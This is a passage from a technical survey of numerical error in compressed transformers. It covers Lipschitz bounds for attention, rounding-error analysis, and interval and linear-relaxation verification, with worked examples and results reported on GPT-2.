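The 1/3 comes from the token's own value, which has weight 1/3 in the average. The 2t²/3 is the variance of the three numbers 0, t and −t. For N tokens, the derivative at a zero token is a times the variance of all the tokens, plus 1/N. The variance appears because, when the other tokens are further apart, a small movement of x shifts the attention weights faster and each shift in weight moves the output further. Kim and colleagues show that vectors behave the same way, and that adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not help.

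### How weight errors enter

Compression affects attention through its inputs and through its own matrices. Errors from earlier layers arrive as changes to the tokens, and a slope like the 67 above multiplies them. Rounding the query and key matrices changes the scores even if the tokens stay the same. Token i's score with token j is xᵢ A xⱼᵀ, where A = W_Q W_Kᵀ/√d_K. Changing A by ΔA changes this score by xᵢ ΔA xⱼᵀ, which is at most ‖ΔA‖ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖. This bound grows with the product of two token lengths, whereas a linear layer's error grows with only one.

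In one dimension, the derivative of token i's output with respect to a is xᵢ times the variance of the tokens under token i's attention weights. Errors in a therefore don't change the output of a token at exactly 0, although that token is the most sensitive to errors in its own position. Errors in a can still have a large effect on a token close to 0. For tokens 1/t, t and −t with a = 1, the derivative for the first token grows from about 4.2 at t = 10 to about 42 at t = 100.

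With vector tokens the growth can be faster, because ΔA can act in directions that A maps to zero. For example, suppose the tokens are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10), A = 0, and the value matrix is the identity. The first token attends equally to all three, and the second coordinate of its output is 0. If compression adds an entry of 0.001 to A, linking the first coordinate of the query to the second coordinate of the key, the first token's scores become 0, 0.1 and −0.1, and the second coordinate of its output moves to 0.67. The same error of 0.001 in a linear layer would move the output by 0.01. Doubling every token multiplies the attention error by nearly eight, because the scores grow fourfold and the values double.

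Errors in the value matrix have a milder effect. An error ΔW_V changes each value vector by at most ‖ΔW_V‖ times the norm of the token's input vector. The attention output is a weighted average of the value vectors, so it changes by at most the largest of these changes.

### What a real model rules out

The theorem applies only when tokens can be arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues point out that attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, as is every function with continuous derivatives. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, add that real inputs are bounded, because a fixed vocabulary and a maximum context length allow only finitely many texts. Attention therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant on real inputs, but this argument gives no useful estimate of it.

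Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) note in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that attention receives normalised vectors in both common layouts, so its inputs lie in a ball whose radius R depends only on the normalisation's parameters. For RMSNorm, R is at most √d × max|g|, the same bound as for the final hidden vector. In the earlier example, this bound is 64.

RMSNorm also rules out the exact arrangement used in the proof, a token at 0 among large ones, because it gives every token a length close to √d before the gain unless the residual stream is almost zero. But a similar arrangement is still possible. A head's query matrix typically maps vectors with thousands of entries to vectors with about a hundred, so it must send many nonzero vectors to zero. A token that points in one of those directions has a score of 0 with every token and attends to all of them equally, like the token at 0. Its sensitivity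 can still be of the order of ‖W_V‖ ‖A‖ R².

Normalisation adds a sensitivity of its own. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, work out the Jacobian of RMSNorm, which is the matrix of its partial derivatives. In the notation used here it is

diag(g)/r × (I − v vᵀ/(d r²)), with r = √(mean of the squared entries of v + ε).

The bracket almost removes any change that only lengthens or shortens v. It leaves changes perpendicular to v as they are, and the factor in front multiplies them by the gain and divides them by r. If r = 0.01 and the gain is 1, perpendicular errors in the residual stream are therefore magnified 100 times. But relative to the size of the output, the effect is smaller. With a uniform gain, changing v by 1% of its length changes the output by at most about 1%.

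Because ε is positive, normalisation followed by attention has a finite Lipschitz constant over all residual streams. It is at most the product of attention's Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius R and the earlier bound for RMSNorm, max|g|/√ε.

Averaging also limits how far a head's output can move. The output is a weighted average of the head's value vectors, so it lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In the one-dimensional example, the output must stay between −10 and 10. Moving the middle token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output to 5.76, and moving the token to 1 moves the output only to 9.999. The slope of 67 therefore describes only small errors, since an error of 1 cannot move this output by more than 10. The hull gives a tighter bound than the Lipschitz constant for large errors, but it does not help bound the effect of small ones, and later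 layers can still magnify the change in the output.

### Bounds that grow with the length of the text

Castin and colleagues give an explicit constant for n tokens of length at most R. They measure the distance between two inputs by the square root of the sum of all squared differences, over every entry of every token. For the masked attention that decoders use, the constant is at most

√3 ‖W_V‖ √(S²(n + 1) + n), where S = ‖A‖ R².

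S is an upper limit on the size of any attention score. For unmasked attention, 4n + 1 replaces n + 1. If S stays fixed, both bounds grow like √n.

They also construct inputs that show why √n is unavoidable. Suppose A has a negative eigenvalue with eigenvector u of length 1. Put one token at Ru and the other n − 1 at −Ru. Each of those n − 1 tokens then has a high score with the lone token and a low score with the rest, so nearly all of its attention goes to the lone token. If the lone token moves by a small distance, so do the outputs of all the others, and the combined distance is √(n − 1) times as large. When W_V is the identity, the constant is at least

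√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−2γR²)),

where γ is either the size of A's most negative real eigenvalue or an eighth of its largest one, whichever is greater. In pretrained BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, γR² is between about 100 and 1,000. The exponential term is then negligible at any realistic length.

The upper bound therefore grows at the right rate in n, but it may still be far too large. For S = 100, n = 1,000 and ‖W_V‖ = 1, the bound is about 5,480. The lone-token construction gives about 32, and a variance argument like the one-dimensional proof gives about 100 if A is a multiple of the identity. Castin and colleagues have a construction that combines the growth in n with the growth in token size, but it needs roughly e^(2γR²) tokens, which is about 10⁸⁷ for γR² = 100. Nobody has shown whether the remaining factor of about 50 at realistic lengths comes from real sensitivity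 or a loose proof.

Very sensitive inputs are also unusual in a measure-theoretic sense. When all the tokens in an arrangement are scaled up together, then for every arrangement outside a set of measure zero, each token ends up attending to a single token, possibly itself, and the local Lipschitz constant settles at or below ‖W_V‖ √n. The arrangement with a token at 0 is one of the exceptions. A worst-case bound must cover the exceptions and everything near them. The limit is also an idealisation, because attention in trained models usually spreads over several tokens.

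Castin and colleagues measured local constants on real text, using passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. They took ten passages at every even length from 2 to 100 tokens and estimated the largest singular value of an attention layer's Jacobian at each passage. In BERT, in a decoder version of BERT and in GPT-2 with random weights, the local constant grew roughly like n^(1/4). When the length n increases a hundredfold, n^(1/4) grows by a factor of 3.2 and √n by a factor of 10.

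In pretrained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because GPT-2's learned position vectors make the average token size depend on text length, even after normalisation, so S changed along with n.

They then searched for inputs with a large local constant. Gradient ascent worked poorly, so they built inputs by hand from the lone-token construction, and on these the constant grew like √n. For the two BERT models, the token vectors in these inputs were about as large as those from real text. For the random GPT-2 they had to be much larger, with a norm of 100 against an average of 27.7 on real text. They fed these inputs straight into an attention layer, and no one has shown that any text would produce them. A proof about all texts would have to rule out such inputs before it could use the smaller constants measured on real passages.

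### Bounds that use the attention pattern

Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, tighten the estimate by using the attention weights at the input in question. As Luo and colleagues state the result, the local constant of one head at X is at most

‖W_V‖ (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ maxᵢ ‖M(Pᵢ)‖), with M(p) = diag(p) − p pᵀ.

P is the matrix of attention weights, Pᵢ is its i-th row, and M(p) is the Jacobian of softmax. The norm of P lies between 1 and √n, and reaches √n when every token puts all its attention on the same token. Heads in trained language models often come close to this by putting most of their weight on the first few tokens, a pattern called an attention sink.

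If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in a row, the norm of M for that row is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This bound is 0 when one token gets all the attention, 1/2 when two tokens share it equally and 1/n when all n tokens do. A head is therefore most sensitive to score changes when its attention is split equally between two tokens. In experiments with vision transformers, Yudin and colleagues found that the attention pattern strongly affects the local constant. Training with a penalty on unfavourable patterns significantly lowered the whole network's constant.

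A bound of this kind holds at a single input. Compression moves the activations by a finite amount, so a guarantee has to cover every point between the original and compressed activations, and the attention weights can change from point to point.

### Removing the dependence on length

Budzinskiy and colleagues avoid the √n by measuring distance differently. They use the largest change in any one token instead of a sum over all tokens. For Euclidean length, their bound on the local constant of a head is

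‖W_V‖ (1 + 2κ ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ R²/√d_K),

where R is the length of the longest token in the input and κ depends on the attention weights. To find κ for one row, split the tokens into two groups, multiply the groups' total weights and then multiply by 4. The best split gives that row's κ, and the bound uses the largest value over all rows. It never exceeds 1. If a row gives 99% of its attention to one token, its κ is only about 0.04.

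The argument takes a few lines. Suppose every token moves by at most a small distance η.

- The value vectors move by at most ‖W_V‖ η, and so does their average if the weights stay fixed.
- Each score changes by at most 2‖A‖Rη, because both the query and the key have moved.
- A score change of at most c changes the attention weights by at most κc in total, to first order. Since every value vector has length at most ‖W_V‖R, the average moves by at most κc‖W_V‖R.

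Adding these contributions gives the bound, with ‖A‖ in place of the product of separate norms. The bound does not depend on the number of tokens. Replacing κ by 1 gives a constant valid over the whole ball of radius R, so it also covers finite changes.

With S = 100, ‖W_V‖ = 1 and the product of separate norms equal to ‖A‖, that constant is 201 for a text of any length. Castin and colleagues also have a bound without n, ‖W_V‖(1 + 3S)e^(2S), but for S = 100 it is about 2 × 10⁸⁹. Most of the improvement over their √n bound comes from the choice of distance. Converted back to a sum over 1,000 tokens, 201 becomes 201 × √1,000, or about 6,360, which is slightly worse than their 5,480. But the largest change in any token is the more convenient measure for a language model, because the logits at a position depend only on the final vector at that position, and all the other layers treat each token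 separately, so their constants stay the same.

The bound uses separate norms for W_Q and W_K because most current language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Rotations preserve length, so they don't affect the bound, but they prevent us from merging the two matrices into one A. Without rotary encoding, we can use the smaller ‖A‖. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* independently derives this Euclidean case. An earlier version of the paper also made claims about how sensitivity scales with depth, but its author removed them after a reader found a counterexample and reviewers found an error in the derivation.

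Budzinskiy and colleagues give a sharper bound for inputs with a massive outlier, a coordinate that is far larger than the others across tokens. Large language models often have such coordinates. For these inputs, only the weights that multiply the outlier matter much. In the extreme case, the score-related part of the bound is multiplied by a factor between 1/d² and 1, depending on how small those weights are.

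The one-dimensional example with tokens 0, 10 and −10 shows how tight these bounds are when everything can be computed exactly.

| Bound | Distance | True local constant | Bound at or around this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudin and colleagues | all tokens together | 67 | 134 |
| Budzinskiy and colleagues | largest token change | 68 | 179 |
| Castin and colleagues (unmasked) | all tokens together | 67 | 625 |

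The bound of 625 holds for every set of three tokens between −10 and 10, which is harder to achieve than a bound for a single input. Replacing κ by 1 in the bound of Budzinskiy and colleagues also makes it hold for that whole set, and raises it only from 179 to 201. An older bound by Hu and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues list in their review, grows with n² and gives 4,800 here. The best of these bounds are within a factor of three of the true value on this input. That factor is small for one layer, but the layer-swapping sum multiplies such factors across layers.

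### A rounded attention head

The same reasoning bounds the local error when compression changes a head's own matrices and the tokens stay fixed. If no token is longer than R, the head's output changes by at most

‖W_V‖ R × min(2, ‖ΔA‖ R²) + ‖ΔW_V‖ R.

The 2 comes from the convex hull, since two sets of attention weights that each add up to one can differ by at most 2 in total, whatever happens to the scores. Below that cap, the contribution from queries and keys grows with R³, as in the two-dimensional example. Budzinskiy and colleagues prove a rounding theorem for attention with the same cubic term, then extend it to a whole model.

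With plausible numbers, the bound easily reaches the cap. Let d = 4096 and d_K = 128, with a gain of 1, so that R = 64. Let ‖W_Q‖ = ‖W_K‖ = 1, and let the rounding step be 0.01 with independent, uniform errors. By the Bai–Yin law, the error in each matrix then has a norm of about 0.22. Allowing for errors in both matrices gives ‖ΔA‖ ≤ 0.043, and multiplying by R² = 4096 gives a possible score change of about 175. The cap applies to anything above 2, so the bound can't rule out that the head moves all of its attention to a different token. The bound would improve on the cap only if the rounding step were about 80 times smaller, which takes more than six extra bits per weight.

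A typical score changes far less than in the worst case. If all the singular values of W_Q and W_K equal 1 and the tokens point in random directions, the standard deviation of the score change is about 0.26. The worst case is about 670 times larger because it requires both tokens to line up with the directions that the weights and the rounding errors stretch most. Real tokens do not point in random directions, so the figure for a trained model could be well above 0.26.

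### L2 attention

Kim and colleagues also propose a form of attention that is Lipschitz over all inputs of a given length. It scores two tokens by the distance between their query and key vectors instead of the dot product:

score = −‖xᵢ W_Q − xⱼ W_K‖² / √d_K, with W_Q = W_K.

The matrix must be shared, because Kim and colleagues prove that the version with separate matrices is not Lipschitz. With a shared matrix, each token is at distance zero from itself, so its own score is always the highest possible and distant tokens get exponentially small weights. In one dimension, with tokens 0, 10 and −10 and weights proportional to exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²), the token at 0 gives each of the other two a weight of about e^(−100). The variance almost vanishes, and the slope falls from 67 to about 1. With separate matrices, a query could lie midway between two very distant keys and far from its own key, and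 the variance would again be unbounded.

Many distant tokens can still outweigh a token's own score if there are enough of them. A thousand tokens at a distance of 2.6 together get about as much weight as the token itself. The distance at which this happens grows like the square root of log N, so the variance grows like log N. The theorem contains the same logarithm. In the Euclidean norm over all N tokens, the Lipschitz constant of the full layer with H heads is at most

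(√N/√d_K) × (4φ⁻¹(N − 1) + 1) × √(Σₕ ‖W_Q,h‖² ‖W_V,h‖²) × ‖W_O‖,

where φ(x) = x e^(x+1) and the sum runs over the heads. The inverse function φ⁻¹ grows more slowly than a logarithm. For N = 1,000 and d_K = 64, the factors before the weight norms multiply to about 74. If distance means the largest absolute entry, the bound has no √N and grows only like log N. The layer also multiplies each head's output by W_Q W_Qᵀ/√d_K, an extra step that the proof requires.

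Neither bound contains R, so both hold without normalisation. For the theorem to apply after compression, the query and key matrix has to be rounded once and shared, because rounding two copies separately could make them differ.

The main drawback of L2 attention is that substituting it for dot-product attention in a trained model changes what the model computes, so developers have to train with it from the start. The same is true of other Lipschitz designs, including dividing the dot products by the width instead of its square root. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) uses Sinkhorn attention, which rescales the attention weights so that each column of P sums to one, as each row already does. Each token then receives a total attention of 1, and the norm of P is exactly 1 instead of up to √n. The resulting bound contains an exponential factor, but it does not depend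 on the length of the text, even when distance is summed over all tokens, and it remains finite after adding a learned gate that scales each head's output.

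## Rounding-error analysis of a transformer on a given input

A Lipschitz constant covers every input in a region, but numerical analysts usually ask how far the computed output can be from the exact output on a particular input. Forward error analysis bounds this distance by combining the rounding error from each operation with the sensitivity of later operations at the values that occur. It extends to compression because a quantized weight is an operand rounded before the multiplication.

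### Condition numbers

The condition number of a function f at x is the ratio of the relative change in the output to the relative change in the input, in the limit of small changes and in the worst direction. If f has a Jacobian J at x, then

κ(f, x) = ‖J(x)‖ ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

The exponential has no global Lipschitz constant, but its condition number at x is only |x|, so a 1% error in x = 2 changes eˣ by about 2%. By contrast, the function x − 1 has Lipschitz constant 1, but its condition number at x = 1.01 is 101, so a 1% increase in x roughly doubles the result.

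A condition number applies only to the given input, so it can be much smaller than a global Lipschitz constant. A bound on particular inputs is enough for some purposes. For example, the half-margin rule needs a bound only on the prefixes of the original model's output.

The standard rounding model is fl(x) = x(1 + δ) with |δ| ≤ u. The unit round-off u is 2^(−μ−1) for a floating-point format with μ mantissa bits. It is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers, 1/256 for bfloat16, 1/16 for the 8-bit format E4M3 and 1/4 for a 4-bit format with one mantissa bit.

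This model does not fit evenly spaced grids or pruning, because both can turn a small weight into zero, a relative error of 100%. For a finished checkpoint, the actual entries of |ΔW| can replace u|W| throughout the analysis.

### What a first-order bound omits at 4 bits

Budzinskiy and colleagues bound the relative output error of a smooth function by κρ + Cρ², where ρ is the relative input error. They prove that C is finite but do not calculate it, and in their final theorem they collect all such terms into an unspecified remainder of order u².

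In 32-bit arithmetic, u² is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the remainder is negligible unless C is enormous. With u = 1/4, u² is only four times smaller than u, so the first-order part alone estimates the error but does not bound it.

The estimate can fail badly for softmax. Suppose a token gives 99% of its attention to one token and 1% to another. Softmax is insensitive to small score changes at this point, so if the larger score falls by 2.3 and the smaller rises by 2.3, the first-order formula gives a total change in the attention weights of about 0.09. The actual total change is 0.98, because the two weights become equal. A relative error of 1/4 in a score of 9.2 changes it by 2.3.

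One can remove the remainder by replacing each condition number with its largest value over a region that contains the activations of both models. But this largest value is again a local Lipschitz constant, so one must still prove that the activations stay in the region.

### Four precisions

Budzinskiy and colleagues give separate unit round-offs to four parts of the computation:

- u_q, the quantization precision, for the weights and activations that enter a matrix product;
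- u_a, the accumulation precision, for the sums inside the product;
- u_r, the residual precision, for the stored residual stream;
- u_w, the working precision, for normalisation, softmax and activation functions.

They assume that u_w ≤ u_a ≤ u_r and that u_q is much larger than the other three, as in common practice. To first order, the error in each entry of a product Wx is then at most

(2u_q + accumulation error) × |W||x|,

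where |W| and |x| contain absolute values. The 2 covers one rounding of the weight and one of the activation. If compression rounds only the weights, it becomes 1.

Because the bound uses absolute values, it ignores cancellation between rounding errors. For independent, normally distributed weights and activations with d = 4096, an entry of |W||x| is about 41 times the typical size of an entry of Wx. With E4M3 weights, the error bound is therefore about 2.5 times the typical output. If the rounding errors are independent with mean zero, however, the typical error is at most a sixteenth of the typical output. Bounds that treat rounding as random can account for this cancellation, but Budzinskiy and colleagues use deterministic worst-case bounds because the probabilistic theory is still immature for nonlinear functions.

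The analysis covers a standard decoder with pre-normalisation, rotary position encoding and no bias terms. All four precisions stay fixed throughout the model, and the analysis ignores overflow. The worst case is over rounding errors for one given input.

### Error through one block

RMSNorm adds very little error of its own. For any input, each entry it computes has a relative error of at most 3.5u_w plus half the accumulation error. LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, which can cause cancellation. If one coordinate is a massive outlier and the others vary by about 1/√d of its size, the bound on LayerNorm's error is at least of order √d × u_w relative to the largest output, or 64u_w for d = 4096. If the others vary by only 1/d of its size, the factor of √d disappears.

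RMSNorm can pass on earlier errors more or less strongly, depending on the norm used to measure them. With a uniform gain, its condition number is at most 1 in the Euclidean norm but can reach (√d + 1)/2 in the maximum norm, or 32.5 for d = 4096. The worst case is a vector with one entry of 1 and 4,095 entries of 1/63. Errors in the 4,095 small entries can be tiny relative to the large entry and still add up to a noticeable change in the vector's length, which rescales the large entry too. If every entry has a small relative error, the largest relative error at most doubles.

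In the feed-forward layer, the condition number depends on which neurons are active. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, is nearly zero and nearly flat for strongly negative inputs, so the weights of neurons in that range contribute almost nothing. Newer models mostly use SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the input together, so its error bound grows with the square of the input's size.

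Softmax is badly conditioned when the scores are large. Two scores of 50 give weights of one half each, but relative errors of 1/16 in opposite directions change the weights to 0.998 and 0.002. Implementations usually subtract the largest score before exponentiating, to avoid overflow, and Budzinskiy and colleagues show that this at most quadruples the sensitivity to score errors. They also explain why the sum in the denominator stays accurate for long texts. If only 100 of a million tokens have appreciable weight, the relative error is about 140u_w, whereas the general bound for adding a million terms is about a million u_w.

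Attention has the longest chain of roundings. Each score depends on a query projection, a key projection, two rotations and a dot product, which together contribute 10u_q. The value projection, the weighted average and the output projection contribute another 6u_q. The table lists these coefficients and the corresponding coefficients when only the weights are rounded. Each coefficient multiplies a product of absolute values or norms, like |W||x| above.

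| Source of error | Weights and activations rounded | Weights only | Weights only, u_q = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward with GELU | 4.5u_q | 2.25u_q | 0.56 |
| Feed-forward with SwiGLU | 6.5u_q | 3.25u_q | 0.81 |
| Attention scores | 10u_q | 2u_q | 0.50 |
| Values and attention output | 6u_q | 2u_q | 0.50 |

The score errors then pass through softmax and multiply the value vectors, which produces the cubic growth described earlier.

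### The whole-model bound

Each of the 2L sub-blocks adds a local rounding error Ψₘ and magnifies the incoming error by at most a factor Λₘ. Budzinskiy and colleagues combine them into

final error ≤ Σₘ Ψₘ Λₘ₊₁ ⋯ Λ₂L + (terms of order u_q²).

This is the layer-swapping sum with first-order factors, and the error is the largest change in any entry of any token's residual vector. For a feed-forward sub-block the factor is

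Λ = 1 + (8/7) × ω × (√d + 1)/2 × R/‖x‖.

The constant 8/7 is an upper bound on the slope of GELU, and ω is the product of the largest absolute row sums of the two weight matrices. R is √d × max|g|, as before, and ‖x‖ is the length of the shortest residual vector. The factor for attention has the same form, with an extra term proportional to R² for the queries and keys.

By this stage, the theorem has discarded much of the information about the particular input, because it replaces softmax's sensitivity with its maximum of 1 and counts every neuron as active. The main input-specific quantity left in the magnification factors is the length of the residual-stream vector. When this vector is longer, normalisation shrinks the errors in it by more.

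For simplicity, the theorem treats all blocks as identical and assumes that ‖x‖ is at least c × m^υ after m sub-blocks, for some exponent υ between 0 and 1. Every Λₘ is then at most 1 + χ/m^υ, where χ grows with the weights and shrinks with c. In a model with 96 sub-blocks and χ = 1, the product of these factors is about 8 × 10²⁸ if the stream does not grow (υ = 0), about 10⁷ if it grows like √m, and 97 if it grows like m. According to Budzinskiy and colleagues, √m is typical early in training. Linear growth means that the blocks keep adding to the stream in one direction, which tends to accompany massive outliers. Even with linear growth, the product is about 3 × 10¹³ if the weights are large enough that χ = 10.

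Rescaling the matrices that write to the residual stream (W_O and the last feed-forward matrix) changes the relative error only if it changes how the stream grows. Halving both matrices halves the error that each branch passes on, but it also makes the stream about half as long, provided that the branches supply most of it. Normalisation then magnifies the errors in the stream twice as much, so the two effects cancel in χ.

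### The tests on GPT-2

Budzinskiy and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks and width 1,600. They compared the trained weights with random weights scaled by the usual 1/√(2L). The norm products were 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude larger in the trained model than in the random one. They call the bound "practically vacuous" even after an adjustment for massive outliers. They do not report the ratio between the bound and the measured error.

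In the random model, the absolute row sums of the two feed-forward matrices multiply to just over 200. If the entries of the residual stream have a typical size of 1, then ‖x‖ and R are both 40, and a rough calculation puts each feed-forward factor at about 4,900. The 48 feed-forward factors alone multiply to about 10¹⁷⁷. If the norm of the residual stream were 100 times as large, the product would still be about 10⁸¹.

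Most of this excess, some 168 orders of magnitude, comes from measuring errors by their largest entry. If errors are measured by Euclidean length instead, the Bai–Yin law gives a product of about 0.46 for the two matrices' norms. Each factor is then about 1.5, and all 48 multiply to about 6 × 10⁸, which is still far too large for 4-bit weights. Trained weights could behave differently.

The researchers measured the actual error by running both models in 32-bit arithmetic on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and comparing the results with a 64-bit run, which they treated as exact. In the random model, the error grew more slowly than any exponential, as the theory predicts. Its logarithm grew roughly like l^0.24 over l sub-blocks, compared with l^0.4 in the bound.

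In the trained model, the error grew exponentially, though slowly, while the theory predicted polynomial growth. An error cannot keep outgrowing a valid upper bound, so one of the theory's assumptions must not hold for this model. According to Budzinskiy and colleagues, it is probably the assumption that the blocks are identical, since the size of the trained weights varies with depth. A version with separate constants for each block would not need that assumption, but it would still contain the enormous products.

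The prediction about rescaling was more accurate. The researchers multiplied W_O and the last feed-forward matrix by a series of constants. In the random model, the absolute error changed in proportion to the constant and the relative error kept the same pattern. In the trained model, the absolute error was not proportional to the constant between factors of 2 and 5, where the way the residual stream grew also changed, but it was proportional again above 5.

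None of these runs used quantized weights. The unit round-off of a 4-bit format is about four million times that of 32-bit arithmetic, so the tests support the first-order theory only when the terms it neglects are tiny.

### Using measured Jacobians

Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, replaces the products of weight norms by the sensitivity of each block at the actual input. If ρₖ is the largest singular value of the residual branch's Jacobian in block k, the relative error in the final hidden state is at most

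ε Σ_ℓ (M_ℓ / ‖X_L‖) (1 + ρ_ℓ₊₁) ⋯ (1 + ρ_L) + (terms of order ε²).

Here ε is the precision of the arithmetic and X_L is the final hidden state. The local error M_ℓ adds up contributions from attention, LayerNorm and the rest of the block. The theorem compares two runs with the same weights, so covering compression would require adding the local effect of ΔW to M_ℓ.

The measured ρₖ can be much smaller than a product of weight norms, but the formula still multiplies one factor per block, so it does not account for any mismatch of directions between blocks. On a single input, this can be avoided by using power iteration to estimate the norm of the product of all the later blocks' Jacobians, which describes their combined effect to first order. Neither Baek nor Budzinskiy and colleagues do this in their theorems.

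Baek did not evaluate the theorem on a trained model. Its constants depend on the hardware and software, and the paper leaves them unspecified. The tests use a risk score that has the same structure as the bound but replaces the hard-to-compute terms with convenient substitutes. The tests therefore measure how well this score correlates with the observed error, without comparing that error to a bound.

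The tests used GPT-2 in two 16-bit formats on WikiText-103, with a 32-bit run as the reference. Across 18 runs of 96 text windows each, the average correlation between the score and the final error was 0.37. Removing the factors for later blocks lowered it to 0.21, which suggests that these factors help predict the error. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in error between windows.

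The score was also moderately good at identifying the blocks responsible for the error. Baek recomputed one block at a time in 32-bit arithmetic and recorded how much the final error fell. On average, about half of the score's top three blocks were among the true top three, and its highest-ranked block was the true highest 26% of the time. The score could help decide which layers should keep more bits, but it gives no guarantee for any of them.

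### A budget without neglected terms

By contrast, the error budget in *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) applies to perturbations of any size and drops no second-order terms, but it needs bounds on the activations throughout a stated region. The paper is mainly about whether extra low-precision layers can make up for missing precision, though its budget for a pre-normalised transformer block can also be used for ordinary weight compression.

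Each component turns limits on its incoming errors into a limit on its outgoing error. Suppose the queries, keys and values have lengths of at most B_Q, B_K and B_V, and errors of at most η_Q, η_K and η_V. No attention score then changes by more than

η_S = (η_Q(B_K + η_K) + B_Q η_K) / √d_K,

and the head's output changes by at most η_V + B_V η_S. The product η_Q η_K is the second-order term that the other two analyses leave in their remainders. The output projection then multiplies this error by the norm of the compressed W_O and adds B_V‖ΔW_O‖. For the feed-forward layer, the budget charges ‖ΔW₁‖ for its effect on the activations and ‖ΔW₂‖ for its effect on the output.

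In the earlier example, the token vectors have length 64, the weights have norm 1 and the rounding errors have norm 0.22. Each query, key and value then has an error of at most about 14, and each attention score can change by at most about 177. The attention line of the budget limits the change in the head's output to about 11,300. The earlier convex-hull cap limits it to 142, so applying this cap would make the attention line about 80 times smaller with no drawback.

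The normalisation line is also pessimistic, because it uses the constant for all inputs, max|g|/√ε, instead of a smaller local one.

The budget also covers rounding of the residual stream. If a model stores the stream on a grid with spacing Δ, an update smaller than Δ/2 can leave it unchanged, and the error bound grows with the number of steps. Soltanalian shows that saving the rounding remainder and adding it to the next update replaces this growth with a bounded term.

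The theory extends its error bound from one block to a whole model by multiplying errors by factors that grow exponentially in L_z T, where L_z is the Lipschitz constant of the residual branch and T is the total length of the computation. It keeps T fixed by making each step smaller as the number of steps rises. A standard transformer doesn't scale down its blocks as depth increases, so T is the number of blocks and the bound again grows exponentially with depth.

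The paper's exact checks use small constructed systems, such as attention with two tokens and one head. Soltanalian describes the results on pretrained models as diagnostics, which show that a mechanism occurs in one checkpoint but do not certify an architecture.

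## Computed bounds with intervals and linear relaxations

The bounds so far summarise each layer by a few norms. A program can use more detail by running the model on ranges instead of single numbers, which is a form of abstract interpretation. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, gives every uncertain weight and activation a lower and an upper limit, and each operation produces a range that contains every possible result. The method is sound, meaning that the final ranges always contain the true outputs. If the final lower limit on the top token's margin is above zero, no choice of weights within the ranges changes the top token.

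### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one hidden neuron and two outputs. The input is 1, so the hidden value is h = w₁ and the logits are w₂h and w₃h. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1.5 and w₃ = 1, the logits are 3 and 2, with a margin of 1. Suppose compression can change each weight by up to 0.2.

To multiply two ranges, one computes the four products of their endpoints and keeps the smallest and the largest. This gives:

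- h between 1.8 and 2.2
- the first logit between 1.3 × 1.8 = 2.34 and 1.7 × 2.2 = 3.74
- the second logit between 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 and 1.2 × 2.2 = 2.64
- the margin between 2.34 − 2.64 = −0.30 and 3.74 − 1.44 = 2.30.

The range for each logit is exact, but the range for the margin is too wide. The first logit is 2.34 only if h = 1.8, and the second is 2.64 only if h = 2.2. The margin equals (w₂ − w₃)h, so it is never below 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18. Therefore, no permitted weight change alters the prediction, but interval propagation cannot prove this.

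For a full layer, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, give a formula in terms of centres and half-widths. If each weight can move by ε, and activation j has centre cⱼ and half-width rⱼ, then output i has half-width

Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ + ε Σⱼ (|cⱼ| + rⱼ).

The first sum carries forward the uncertainty from earlier layers, and the ε|cⱼ| terms add the uncertainty from this layer's own weights. The remaining terms, εrⱼ, come from multiplying an uncertain weight by an uncertain activation, which makes even a matrix multiplication nonlinear.

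### Why the ranges widen

The margin came out too wide because both logits depend on h, and interval arithmetic does not track that dependence. Residual connections create the same problem in every block. Suppose a residual value v lies between −1 and 1 and a branch adds −0.5v to it. The result, 0.5v, lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and returns −1.5 to 1.5. After 64 such sub-blocks, the true range is 1.8 × 10¹⁹ times narrower than at the start, while the computed range is 1.9 × 10¹¹ times wider. The layer-swapping sum has the same growth factor for branches with Lipschitz constant 0.5.

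A second source of slack is the wrapping effect. Interval propagation encloses each layer's output in a new box with sides parallel to the axes, even if the true set of outputs has another shape. If we rotate a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains the result is √2 times as wide. Eight such rotations return every point to where it started, but the computed box is 16 times too wide.

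The effect is stronger in high dimensions. Although a rotation doesn't lengthen any vector, a typical rotation in 4,096 dimensions widens a box by a factor of about 51, because the absolute values in each row of its matrix add up to about 51.

### Linear relaxation of a product

Linear relaxation bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions of its inputs, whereas intervals use constants. The verifier starts at the output and substitutes these functions into one another until the bound is a linear function of the original uncertain quantities. Terms that contain the same variable combine before the verifier inserts the variables' ranges. In the residual example, v and −0.5v combine into 0.5v, and the eight rotations combine into the identity.

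A ReLU whose input can have either sign, between l < 0 and u > 0, lies below the straight line that joins its values at l and u. It lies above any line αx with α between 0 and 1. Products need planes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, introduced a pair of planes for the products of query and key entries. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, the planes are

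xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y and xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

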